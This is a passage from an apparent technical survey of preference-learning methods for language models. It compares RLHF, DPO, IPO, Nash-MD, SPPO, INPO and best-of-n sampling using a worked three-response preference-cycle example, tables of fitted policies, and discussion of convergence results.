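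Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for RLHF with uniformly sampled pairs. Their theorem covers anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, which they call hidden context. This can be the annotator's identity or the instruction the annotator was given. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, for example, some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When a reward model is trained on the combined data, the two instructions have the same effect as two groups of people who disagree.

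In the twenty-annotator example, if developers sample all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.20. These rewards predict 50% for A over B, 45% for B over C and 55% for C over A, each ten percentage points below the true share. They still match all three average win rates exactly, because each response's win rate is predicted too low against one opponent and too high by the same amount against the other.

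With a reference policy of one third each, the rewards lead to these policies:

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a weak penalty, PPO and DPO nearly always give C, although 55% prefer B to C. They also treat A and B alike, although 60% prefer A to B.

The choice of pairs can change the Borda winner because of how the training loss weights them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry loss measures the gap between true and predicted preferences on each pair, weighted by how often the data include that pair. If some scores fit every pair perfectly, the weights make no difference with unlimited data. If no scores can fit every pair, as when preferences form a cycle, the fit is closest on the pairs that annotators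 compare most often.

| Pairs compared | Fitted rewards (A, B, C) | Policy at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | (0, 0, 0.20) | (0.11, 0.11, 0.79) |
| A–B and B–C three times as often as A–C | (0.16, 0, 0.04) | (0.67, 0.13, 0.20) |
| B–C ten times as often as the others | (0, 0.17, 0.03) | (0.13, 0.70, 0.17) |

The annotators' opinions are the same in all three rows, but the favourite is different in each. The second row is the earlier case in which B makes up 60% of the comparison responses, which could happen because the model words B in three ways. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of one answer. A proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

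Many developers record only which response in each pair the majority preferred and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the example, each response beats one other, so all three get the same score and the policy stays at the reference for every τ.

The Nash policy avoids this problem because it depends on the preference function itself. Comparing one pair more often makes the estimate for that pair more precise without changing the target. This advantage requires a preference model flexible enough to represent the cycle.

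### Fixed data and fresh samples

The equivalence of PPO and DPO assumes that the comparisons cover every response. Suppose the data contain only comparisons between A and B. At τ = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when A is about 58 times as likely as B. A policy that gives a third response, C, a probability of 0.01 has the same loss as one that gives it 0.99, as long as the ratio of A to B is the same. PPO generates its own responses during training, so if C becomes common, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. The reward model may score C inaccurately, since C isn't in its training data either, but the penalty still discourages the policy from moving far from the reference policy.

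A related problem affects responses that are in the data. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, so it can fall while both become less likely. If the chosen response's probability halves and the rejected one's drops to a tenth, the loss improves, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that both probabilities often fall in practice. Lambert adds that the exact effect on the finished model is not well understood, but that this drop may help explain why methods that sample during training do better.

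Online DPO addresses both problems by collecting new pairs during training. The current model generates several responses to a prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and the usual DPO loss applies to that pair. The judge is normally a reward model, since people can't label responses quickly enough.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much fresh samples matter. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. The same reward model scored all the responses, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as its pair. Offline DPO took all its responses from the starting model. Semi-online DPO updated the generating model every five or ten training steps, and online DPO updated it after every step. They compared these with group relative policy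 optimisation (GRPO), a method related to PPO that compares each response's score with the average score of several others instead of training a second network to estimate the expected score.

The table gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for which another language model compares each answer with a baseline answer. The last column gives accuracy on Math500, a mathematics test, for separately trained models whose answers were checked by a program.

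| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 55.0% | 58.1% |

Moving from offline to online DPO gained 30 percentage points with the first judge, whereas online DPO and GRPO differed by only eight. On Arena-Hard, a second instruction benchmark, online DPO scored higher than GRPO with the GPT-4 judge but lower with the GPT-4o judge. The choice between the two loss functions therefore seems to matter less than whether the training responses come from a recent version of the model. The experiment didn't include PPO, so it supports that conclusion for PPO only indirectly.

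Semi-online DPO did nearly as well as online DPO while updating the generating model a tenth as often. On the mathematics task, updating every 100 steps scored 58.9%, no worse than updating after every step. Less frequent updates are more efficient because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest weights.

When annotators disagree in a cycle, sampling from the current model can also change the target. Suppose people judge pairs drawn from the current policy, and each update treats that policy as a fixed source of pairs. Training can come to rest at a mixed policy only if, for every response y,

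P(y ≻ π) = average over y' drawn from π of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y')).

This is the earlier Borda condition, except that the opponents now come from the current policy. If the policy stays mixed as τ shrinks, the log-ratio rewards all shrink towards zero and the right side approaches one half. Every response then ties with the policy, which is how the example defined the Nash policy. At τ = 0.1, the resting point gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.41, while offline DPO gives C a probability of 0.79.

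The condition doesn't guarantee that training will settle at that point instead of circling it. It also requires a judge whose preferences can form a cycle. A reward model that gives each response one score can't produce such cycles, so the online DPO of Lanchantin and colleagues still trains toward the response its reward model scores highest.

### When the model cannot express the optimum

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response. A real language model has a fixed number of weights, and changing them to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail badly as a result, even with unlimited data and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

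Their example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 1. Training can make y₁ more likely only by raising θ, which makes the best response, y₂, less likely.

Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. DPO raises θ to make y₁ more likely than y₃. At τ = 2 it reaches θ = 0.5, where y₂ has a probability of only 0.19 and the expected reward has fallen to 0.88. PPO with an accurate reward model would instead lower θ and raise the expected reward to about 1.13, because it samples responses and the reward model scores y₂ highest, however rarely y₂ appears in the comparisons. If most of the comparisons had been between y₁ and y₂, DPO would also have lowered θ.

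Earlier work traced DPO's failures to data that cover too few responses. The starting policy here produces every response a third of the time, so coverage alone doesn't prevent the failure. The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each response in the dataset to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a public preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They didn't run PPO, so the results show that DPO left room for improvement, but not whether PPO would have achieved it.

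A reward model can also be too limited, in which case DPO can do better than PPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods in each case, assuming unlimited data and preferences that come from a true reward.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
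| Language model cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

In the lower-left case, they also construct an example in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it imitate the RLHF objective. This is consistent with the strong results for online DPO on an eight-billion-parameter model, because the theorem shows that a gap can exist, and a model of that size may be flexible enough to make it small.

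Shi and colleagues checked their predictions with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They limited the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the language model was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a standard reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's log-ratio reward as the data became scarcer.

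The last result arises because DPO has a harder function to learn. A reward model only scores finished responses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so to express the same preferences it must also predict how each token affects the reward of everything that might follow. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d possible features. With n comparisons, a reward model's error shrinks like k log d / n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d / n. The faster rate requires an estimator designed to look for a small number of features, so ordinary reward-model training may gain less.

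Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which tries to explain why training through a reward model can help even though the model contains no information that wasn't already in the comparisons. They find the most support for the explanation that judging a response is often easier than producing a good one. If so, the comparisons are enough to learn a simple reward model, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that would score highly under such a model.

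All of these results assume a true reward exists. A preference cycle has no true reward, so more capacity would bring PPO and DPO closer to the policies in the example's tables, but no closer to the Nash policy.

### The case for DPO

The main argument for DPO is that developers can train on a stored dataset without a reward model, a second player or generating responses during training. They can also compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance, which Lambert says halves peak memory use compared with running the reference model alongside the model being trained. Nash-RS, by contrast, needs a preference model and fresh responses from two policies for every prompt.

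Lambert thinks reinforcement learning outperforms DPO by a small margin, but that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with DPO, which makes it quick to try different data. Developers have trained widely used models such as Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 with DPO or its variants. Running DPO online is more complicated. Lanchantin and colleagues needed an eight-billion-parameter reward model, as well as eight GPUs to generate responses in addition to the 32 used for training.

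DPO's defenders can also question whether a Nash method would produce a different policy. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the Nash policy always gives the highest-scoring response, and DPO's optimum approaches the same policy as τ shrinks. Where annotators broadly agree, or disagree in a way that scores can capture, the added complexity of a preference game does not lead to a better policy.

The agreement holds only in that limit. At a fixed τ, the two methods stop at different distances from the reference because DPO measures rewards in log-odds and the preference game measures them in win probability. For example, if the reference policy gives two responses equally often and a 73% majority prefers the first, then at τ = 1 DPO gives the first response 73% of the time and the regularised Nash policy gives it 56%. When an experiment uses the same τ for both methods, DPO can therefore move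 further from the reference, and a difference in the results may come from that rather than from the solution concept.

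## From a fixed opponent to self-play: IPO, Nash-MD and later Nash methods

Reward modelling and DPO turn preferences into scores measured in log-odds, while IPO and the methods derived from it use win rates. IPO trains a model to win comparisons against a fixed opponent. Most of the later methods keep IPO's objective but replace the fixed opponent with some version of the model being trained, which changes the target to the regularised Nash policy.

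### Near-certain preferences

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO to cure a problem that arises when nearly everyone prefers one response to another. They start from a general objective called ΨPO:

maximise over π the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), minus τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from π, y' comes from a fixed policy μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. In practice μ is the model that generated the dataset. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds function Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) gives the same solution as RLHF and DPO. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, so the first term is the policy's win rate against μ.

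Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a win rate from 99% to 99.3% increases them about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. If every annotator prefers y to y', the Bradley–Terry scores must be infinitely far apart, so the best policy never gives y', however large τ is.

Small datasets make this common. Suppose 80% of people prefer y to y' and developers ask three of them. About half the time, all three will choose y and the data will look unanimous. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less than DPO, which has no separate reward model, because in practice a reward model's scores stay finite and this keeps the policy closer to the reference.

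A win rate cannot exceed one, so IPO's penalty always has some effect. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the preferred response 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% of the time at both values of τ.

In one of their small simulations, Azar and colleagues used a dataset of three comparisons, in which y₁ beat y₂, y₂ beat y₃ and y₁ beat y₃. At every τ they tried, DPO moved towards always giving y₁. At τ = 1, the IPO loss is lowest when y₁, y₂ and y₃ have probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

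Another of their simulations, with four responses, is less convincing. In it, y₄ beats each of the others 75% of the time, while y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time but usually loses to y₃ and y₄. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours y₄ and DPO favours y₁, and they attribute the difference to the 99% preference. But if the data include every pair equally often, DPO ranks responses by average win rate, which is 75% for y₄ and just under 50% for y₁. With enough data and training, DPO should also favour y₄. The reported difference probably comes from the sampled comparisons or the training run.

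Munos and colleagues give a firmer example of log-odds and win rates ranking policies differently. Their three responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the model must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The highest average score, 0.73, comes from giving the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Always giving the third response scores only 0.69, yet people prefer it to that mixture 50.5% of the time. So even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, a language model that cannot express every policy may be unable to maximise both average score and win rate.

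### The IPO loss

The policy that maximises IPO's objective has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the win rate against μ as the reward:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ) / τ) / N,

where N makes the probabilities add up to one. A single comparison doesn't reveal P(y ≻ μ), which is an average over many opponents. Azar and colleagues show that minimising the following loss over the dataset gives the same policy:

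( log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ) )².

IPO's loss is smallest when the log-ratio of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected response by 1/(2τ), and it rises if the gap widens further. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

When annotators disagree about a pair, some labels push the gap up and others push it down, and the average target is (P(y ≻ y') − ½) / τ. In the twenty-annotator example at τ = 0.1, the targets put A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 0.5 and C ahead of A by 1.5. No policy can satisfy all three, because gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The least-squares compromise leaves A and B level and puts C ahead of both by 0.5. That lead equals the difference between C's win rate against a uniform opponent (53.3%) and that of A or B (48.3%), divided by τ.

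This argument requires both responses in each pair to come independently from μ, and μ to cover every response that the reference policy can give. Azar and colleagues show that if the dataset never includes a third response, infinitely many policies minimise the loss. The same gap in coverage affects DPO.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still be more likely to give the rejected response than the preferred one. This happens when the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability more than 1/(2τ) higher than the preferred response's. The rejected response must therefore start out more than 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one at τ = 0.5, and more than 148 times as likely at τ = 0.1. Such ratios are not extreme for long responses, because log-probabilities add up over every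 token. The result follows from the KL penalty, which limits how much IPO corrects the reference policy.

### What the fixed opponent changes

With only two possible responses, IPO gives the same policy as the regularised Nash method. If a share p of annotators prefers y to y', the win rate of y exceeds that of y' by p − ½ against any mixture of the two, so the choice of opponent doesn't affect the result. The two policies can differ only when there are at least three responses.

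In the three-response example, IPO with a uniform opponent gives almost the same policies as the reversed acceptance rule printed for Nash-RS. At τ = 0.1, IPO's policy is (0.27, 0.27, 0.45), close to the regularised Nash policy of (0.25, 0.33, 0.42). At τ = 0.01, IPO gives C a probability of 0.99, whereas the regularised Nash policy is about (0.16, 0.47, 0.37).

The difference between IPO's policy and the regularised Nash policy appears only when each is compared with a well-chosen third policy. At τ = 0.01, always giving B beats IPO's policy 54.9% of the time, while no policy beats the regularised Nash policy more than 50.3% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the strongest opponent of both is always giving C, which beats IPO's policy 52.7% of the time and the regularised Nash policy 52.1% of the time. When the two are compared directly, annotators prefer IPO's policy almost exactly half the time at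 both values of τ, because the Nash policy of this game ties with every policy.

IPO's target also depends on the source of the comparison responses. If B makes up 60% of them, with A and C at 20% each, IPO at τ = 0.01 gives A a probability of 0.94 instead of favouring C. IPO fixes infinite scores, but like a reward model it favours whichever response does best against the pool of comparison responses.

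A fixed opponent is enough for some purposes. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to problems with constraints and gives guarantees for finite datasets. An online version of its algorithm no longer requires the original data to cover every response.

### Making the current model the opponent

An obvious way to remove the dependence on μ is to solve IPO's problem, make the resulting model the new opponent and repeat. In the example, this works at τ = 0.1, where the policies settle at the regularised Nash policy, but fails at τ = 0.01. There, the first model, trained against a uniform opponent, nearly always gives C, the next nearly always gives B, the next A, and then the cycle repeats. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, warn that this greedy strategy is unstable because each policy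 may be far from the last.

Online-IPO changes the opponent more gradually. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the IPO loss but draws both responses in each pair from the current model. A trained preference model then labels the pair, and the language model takes one gradient step before generating more responses. Each step treats the sampled responses as fixed data and ignores how the weights affect which responses the model samples.

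Training can come to rest only at a policy that satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ) / N.

This is IPO's solution with π in place of μ, so the policy is the best reply to itself. If two players both use it, neither has a reason to switch, so it is the regularised Nash policy. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average Online-IPO update points in the same direction as the self-play update, in which a model improves its win rate against a frozen copy of itself.

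Online-IPO updates the probabilities of both responses in a pair, while the policy-gradient version of self-play updates only one of them. Using both responses can make the updates less noisy, although the two methods have the same target.

Online DPO does not have this property. Calandriello and colleagues show that, with two responses, online DPO and Online-IPO share a resting point only when annotators are evenly split. This is again because DPO measures preferences in log-odds and IPO measures them in win rates.

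### Several opponents in one formula

Munos and colleagues train language models for the preference game with a policy gradient. The model generates a response y, an opponent π' generates a response to compare it with, and the average update is

∇log π(y) × [ P(y ≻ π') − ½ − τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ].

The update makes y more likely when its win rate exceeds ½ by more than the penalty. Subtracting ½ reduces noise without changing the average update. Liu and colleagues compare several methods using almost the same formula, but they print the penalty as −∇(τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y))). That term averages to zero over responses from the current policy, so their version would have no penalty.

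The methods differ in the choice of π'. In self-play, π' is the current policy. Nash-MD, short for Nash mirror descent, uses a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies:

π'(y) = π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β / N.

Setting β = 0 gives self-play, and setting β = 1 makes the reference policy the opponent, which gives IPO's target with μ = π_ref. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation tests, β values between 0.125 and 0.375 worked better than either extreme.

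Nash-EMA uses an exponential moving average of the model's past weights as the opponent. The idea comes from fictitious play, a classical method in which each player responds to the average of the other's past play. Averaging weights only approximates averaging policies, but it requires storing one extra model instead of every past one. Nash-RS, by contrast, uses the worst-case opponent.

To see how the choice matters, suppose training on the example has reached (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), so the model gives C too often. The table shows each opponent at τ = 0.1 and how often A, B and C would beat it. The table leaves out Nash-EMA because its opponent depends on the whole history of training.

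| Method | Opponent (A, B, C) | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed uniform opponent | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Self-play, Online-IPO | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 39.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.25 | (0.15, 0.15, 0.70) | 40.9% | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| Nash-RS | (0.12, 0.48, 0.40) | 48.9% | 50.8% | 49.4% |

C still earns the highest reward against the fixed opponent, where only the KL penalty limits its probability, but B earns the highest reward against the other three opponents. Nash-RS is the only method whose opponent has already shifted to B, the response that beats C. The responses' win rates against this opponent are also closer together, because there is less to gain from any one response once the opponent has adapted.

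IPO-MD applies the IPO loss to pairs drawn from Nash-MD's mixture. Calandriello and colleagues prove that it has the same fixed point as Nash-MD with the same β. The two methods reach that point differently because Nash-MD learns from the current policy's responses, whereas IPO-MD learns from the mixture's.

A language model can't sample exactly from the geometric mixture, so developers blend the two models' predictions for each next token. This is easy to compute but gives a different distribution over whole responses.

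### Which methods reach the Nash policy

The comparison table by Liu and colleagues lists only Online-IPO and Nash-RS as converging to the Nash policy, and lists Nash-MD, Nash-EMA and IPO-MD as failing to do so. The Nash-MD entry conflicts with the proof by Munos and colleagues only because two algorithms share the name.

The proof concerns the tabular algorithm, which at each step forms the geometric mixture with β = ητ, where η is the step size, and then reweights that mixture:

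next policy(y) = π'(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π')) / N.

The step size shrinks during training, so β shrinks and the opponent approaches the current policy. After T steps with η = 2 / (τ(t + 2)) at step t, the KL divergence from the regularised Nash policy to the current policy is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). This bound proves that the tabular algorithm converges, but it is loose. In the example at τ = 0.1, training starts from the reference policy, where the divergence is only 0.022, and the bound doesn't fall below that until about 36,000 steps.

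The neural version keeps β fixed, so the opponent never quite becomes the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues show that, where training settles, the mixture is a regularised Nash policy for a game with a stronger penalty of τ / (1 − β). The trained model is the best reply to that mixture and differs slightly from it.

The error is small in the example. At τ = 0.1 and β = 0.25, Nash-MD would settle at (0.25, 0.32, 0.43), while the target is (0.25, 0.33, 0.42). At τ = 0.01, it would settle at (0.12, 0.50, 0.39), while the target is (0.16, 0.47, 0.37). Liu and colleagues are therefore right about the neural version with a fixed β, but calling this modest bias a failure to converge overstates it. A developer could also remove the bias by training with τ(1 − β) and deploying the mixture instead of the trained model, if sampling from the mixture were exact.

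Nash-EMA has no convergence proof. If training does converge, the average of past weights approaches the current weights, so the opponent becomes the model itself. Training can then converge only to the regularised Nash policy.

| Method | Entry in the table of Liu and colleagues | Where training can rest | Proof of convergence with freely adjustable probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, shrinking β | Not listed separately | Regularised Nash policy | Yes |
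| Nash-MD and IPO-MD, fixed β | Does not converge | Close to the regularised Nash policy | Not to that policy |
| Nash-EMA | Does not converge | Regularised Nash policy | None |
| Online-IPO | Converges | Regularised Nash policy | Yes, from later work |
| Nash-RS, correct acceptance rule | Converges | Regularised Nash policy | Yes, since the objective is concave |

None of these proofs covers a neural network.

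### SPPO and INPO: Nash methods with simple losses

Policy-gradient training is harder to run than DPO, so several groups looked for losses to minimise over a stored batch of comparisons. SPPO and INPO work in rounds. In each round, the current model π_t generates responses, a preference model compares them, and ordinary supervised training produces the next model.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, follows the multiplicative weights method, a standard way to solve two-player games:

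π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / N.

SPPO makes responses that beat the current model more likely and the others less likely. It does not penalise moving away from the original reference policy, so it aims at the unregularised Nash policy.

To turn this into a loss, SPPO samples K responses per prompt and compares them all with one another, which takes on the order of K² calls to the preference model. Each response's average result estimates its win rate, and training minimises

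( log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η (P(y ≻ π_t) − ½) )².

The exact update has log N where this loss has η/2. Win rates against π_t average one half over π_t's own responses, so log N is at least η/2. The two are close when η is small or the responses have similar win rates.

DPO and IPO look only at the gap between two responses. With one pair and a unanimous label, SPPO sets a separate target for each response, so that the chosen one should become more likely and the rejected one less likely. Write a for log(π(y⁺) / π_t(y⁺)) divided by η, and b for the same quantity for y⁻. The three losses are then:

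| Loss | Formula | At the start | After both probabilities fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(a − b) | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| IPO | (a − b − 1)² | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| SPPO | (a − ½)² + (b + ½)² | 0.50 | 4.67 |

The last column uses η = 1 and returns to the case where the chosen response's probability halves and the rejected one's drops to a tenth. This counts as progress under both DPO and IPO, but it raises SPPO's loss more than ninefold. Wu and colleagues regard this difference as one of SPPO's main advantages over pairwise losses.

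Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the pairwise form and restores the penalty. With η as the step size (they use the same letter for its inverse), the update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / N.

If τ is zero, INPO's update is the same as SPPO's. INPO's update is also close to Nash-MD's. Both methods start from the same mixture of current and reference policies, but INPO measures the win rate against the current policy, while Nash-MD measures it against the mixture.

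Dividing the update for one response by the update for another cancels N, as in DPO, and the trick from IPO replaces average win rates with single comparisons. The resulting loss is

( log(π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)) − ητ log(π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻)) − (1 − ητ) log(π_t(y⁺) / π_t(y⁻)) − η/2 )².

If ητ = 1, the current model drops out of the middle terms and this becomes the IPO loss on fresh data, so minimising it is the unstable greedy strategy. A smaller step keeps each new model close to the previous one. INPO needs only one comparison per pair and doesn't estimate any response's average win rate, so it requires fewer calls to the preference model than SPPO when K is large.

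Direct Nash optimisation (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the closest of these methods to DPO. Its theoretical version fits the model to differences in win rate with a cross-entropy loss. Wu and colleagues point out that the practical version used the DPO loss on new comparisons in each round, added GPT-4 answers to the training data, and had GPT-4 score the responses. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) describes practical DNO as iterative DPO. DNO's results are therefore weak evidence for the Nash target itself.

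### Averages and final models

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the SPPO models from rounds 1 to T approaches the Nash policy, with a duality gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This is average-iterate convergence. To use the average, a developer would have to store every model and pick one at random for each prompt. Last-iterate convergence, in which the final model itself approaches the Nash policy, is much more useful for language models.

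SPPO's final model can move in the wrong direction. Write π* for the unregularised Nash policy. From the update formula, one exact round changes the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_t) by

log N − η P(π* ≻ π_t).

In the example, π* scores one half against every policy, so the second term is always η/2. Since log N is at least η/2, each round moves the model further from the Nash policy, or leaves it at the same distance if all three responses tie. The successive models spiral outward around the Nash policy while their average approaches it.

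The circling happens because each model replies to an opponent that is already out of date. Suppose the new model's win rates were instead measured against the new model itself:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1})) / N.

This is a proximal step, equivalent to solving the regularised game with τ = 1/η and the previous model as the reference policy. In the example, each step reduces the divergence from the Nash policy by exactly KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t). The table compares the two updates from a uniform start with η = 10.

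| Round | KL(π* ‖ π_t), SPPO update | KL(π* ‖ π_t), proximal step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.041 |

The contrast depends on the preference cycle, so the problem would never appear in a preference model without cycles. If a Condorcet winner exists, π* beats the current model, so the second term in SPPO's formula exceeds η/2 and small steps do approach the target.

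A developer can't take a proximal step directly, because the new model appears on both sides of the formula. Methods from 2024 to 2026 avoid this problem in several ways. Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) and proximal-point methods solve a regularised game approximately, move the reference policy to the solution and repeat, so each round needs its own inner training run.

Extragradient methods, such as EGPO, take a trial step, measure win rates against the resulting model, then return to the starting point and take the real step using those measurements. Mirror-prox methods do the same with multiplicative updates. The trial step accounts for how the opponent will change, but it roughly doubles the computation per round. Optimistic methods avoid this by using the change since the previous round to predict the next one. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online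 Mirror Descent* uses this approach to improve INPO's bound on the duality gap from order 1/√T to order 1/T.

A fixed reference policy also stops the spiral by pulling every model back towards the same point, which is why INPO has a last-iterate guarantee too. Zhang and colleagues prove that its final model approaches the regularised Nash policy at a rate of 1/T, the same rate as Nash-MD but with a larger constant. They assume the log-ratio log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) stays within a fixed bound. With exact updates starting from the reference policy, the log-ratio never exceeds 1/τ, so the assumption only matters for the approximate updates of a real language model.

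*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proves a faster convergence guarantee for extragradient steps on the regularised game, with the error shrinking by a constant factor each round. With noisy estimates from samples, the error stops shrinking at a level that depends on the batch size, so a faster algorithm is of little use without more comparisons. These methods all have the same target as Nash-MD and INPO but make it easier to reach.

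### Changing the game

Other proposals change the target. Multiplayer Nash preference optimisation (MNPO) replaces the single opponent with a population of policies. Whether this changes the equilibrium depends on the payoff. If each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, and all of them use the same policy, each faces the same problem as in the two-player game, so the shared equilibrium is still the regularised Nash policy.

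The equilibrium can change if annotators choose the best answer from a larger set. Suppose three players each give a response and one of the twenty annotators picks a favourite, choosing at random between identical responses. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium in which all three players use the same policy is about (0.21, 0.39, 0.40), compared with (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) for two players. B's share falls because it depends on B beating C head to head, which matters less when a third answer is present. The pairwise preference function isn't enough to compute the new equilibrium, since two populations can have the same preferences on every pair and still differ in how often they rank each response first.

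*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* keeps two players but has them consider how much a response's win rate varies across the opponent's possible answers, as well as its average. Mild risk aversion moves the equilibrium slightly. With extreme risk aversion, only a response's lowest win rate against any answer counts, which is 35% for A, 40% for B and 45% for C. Without a KL penalty, the policy would then always give C. The paper also shows that this kind of risk aversion preserves enough of the game's structure for self-play to work, so training still needs only one model.

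In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), a leader gives a response, and a follower sees it before giving its own. Mixing no longer protects the leader, because the follower replies to the leader's actual response. Without a penalty, the leader's best choice is the response with the highest worst-case win rate, which is again C. If a Condorcet winner exists, the leader gives that response, as the Nash policy would.

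The follower instead learns to produce an answer that people prefer to the one it is given. A developer can use it to revise the leader's answers. In the example, it would replace C with B, which 55% of annotators prefer. But if the developer kept passing the follower its own revisions, it would replace B with A and then A with C, returning to the original answer.

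## Best-of-n sampling and training on the best samples

Nash-RS, DPO, IPO and the self-play methods all change the model's weights. Best-of-n sampling keeps the weights fixed and selects the highest-scoring of n responses each time someone sends a prompt. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that a developer whose preferences change only has to update the reward model. However, the model must generate n responses to produce each answer.

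### The distribution it produces

Write F(y) for the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n responses scores no higher than y only if all n do, which has probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n score strictly lower gives the best-of-n policy:

π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

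Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* for the case where no two responses have the same score. When each response has a tiny probability, as most long responses do, the formula is close to n F(y)^(n−1) π_ref(y). It uses the reward model's scores only to rank the responses, so doubling every score has no effect on best-of-n sampling, although it would change the RLHF policy at a given τ.

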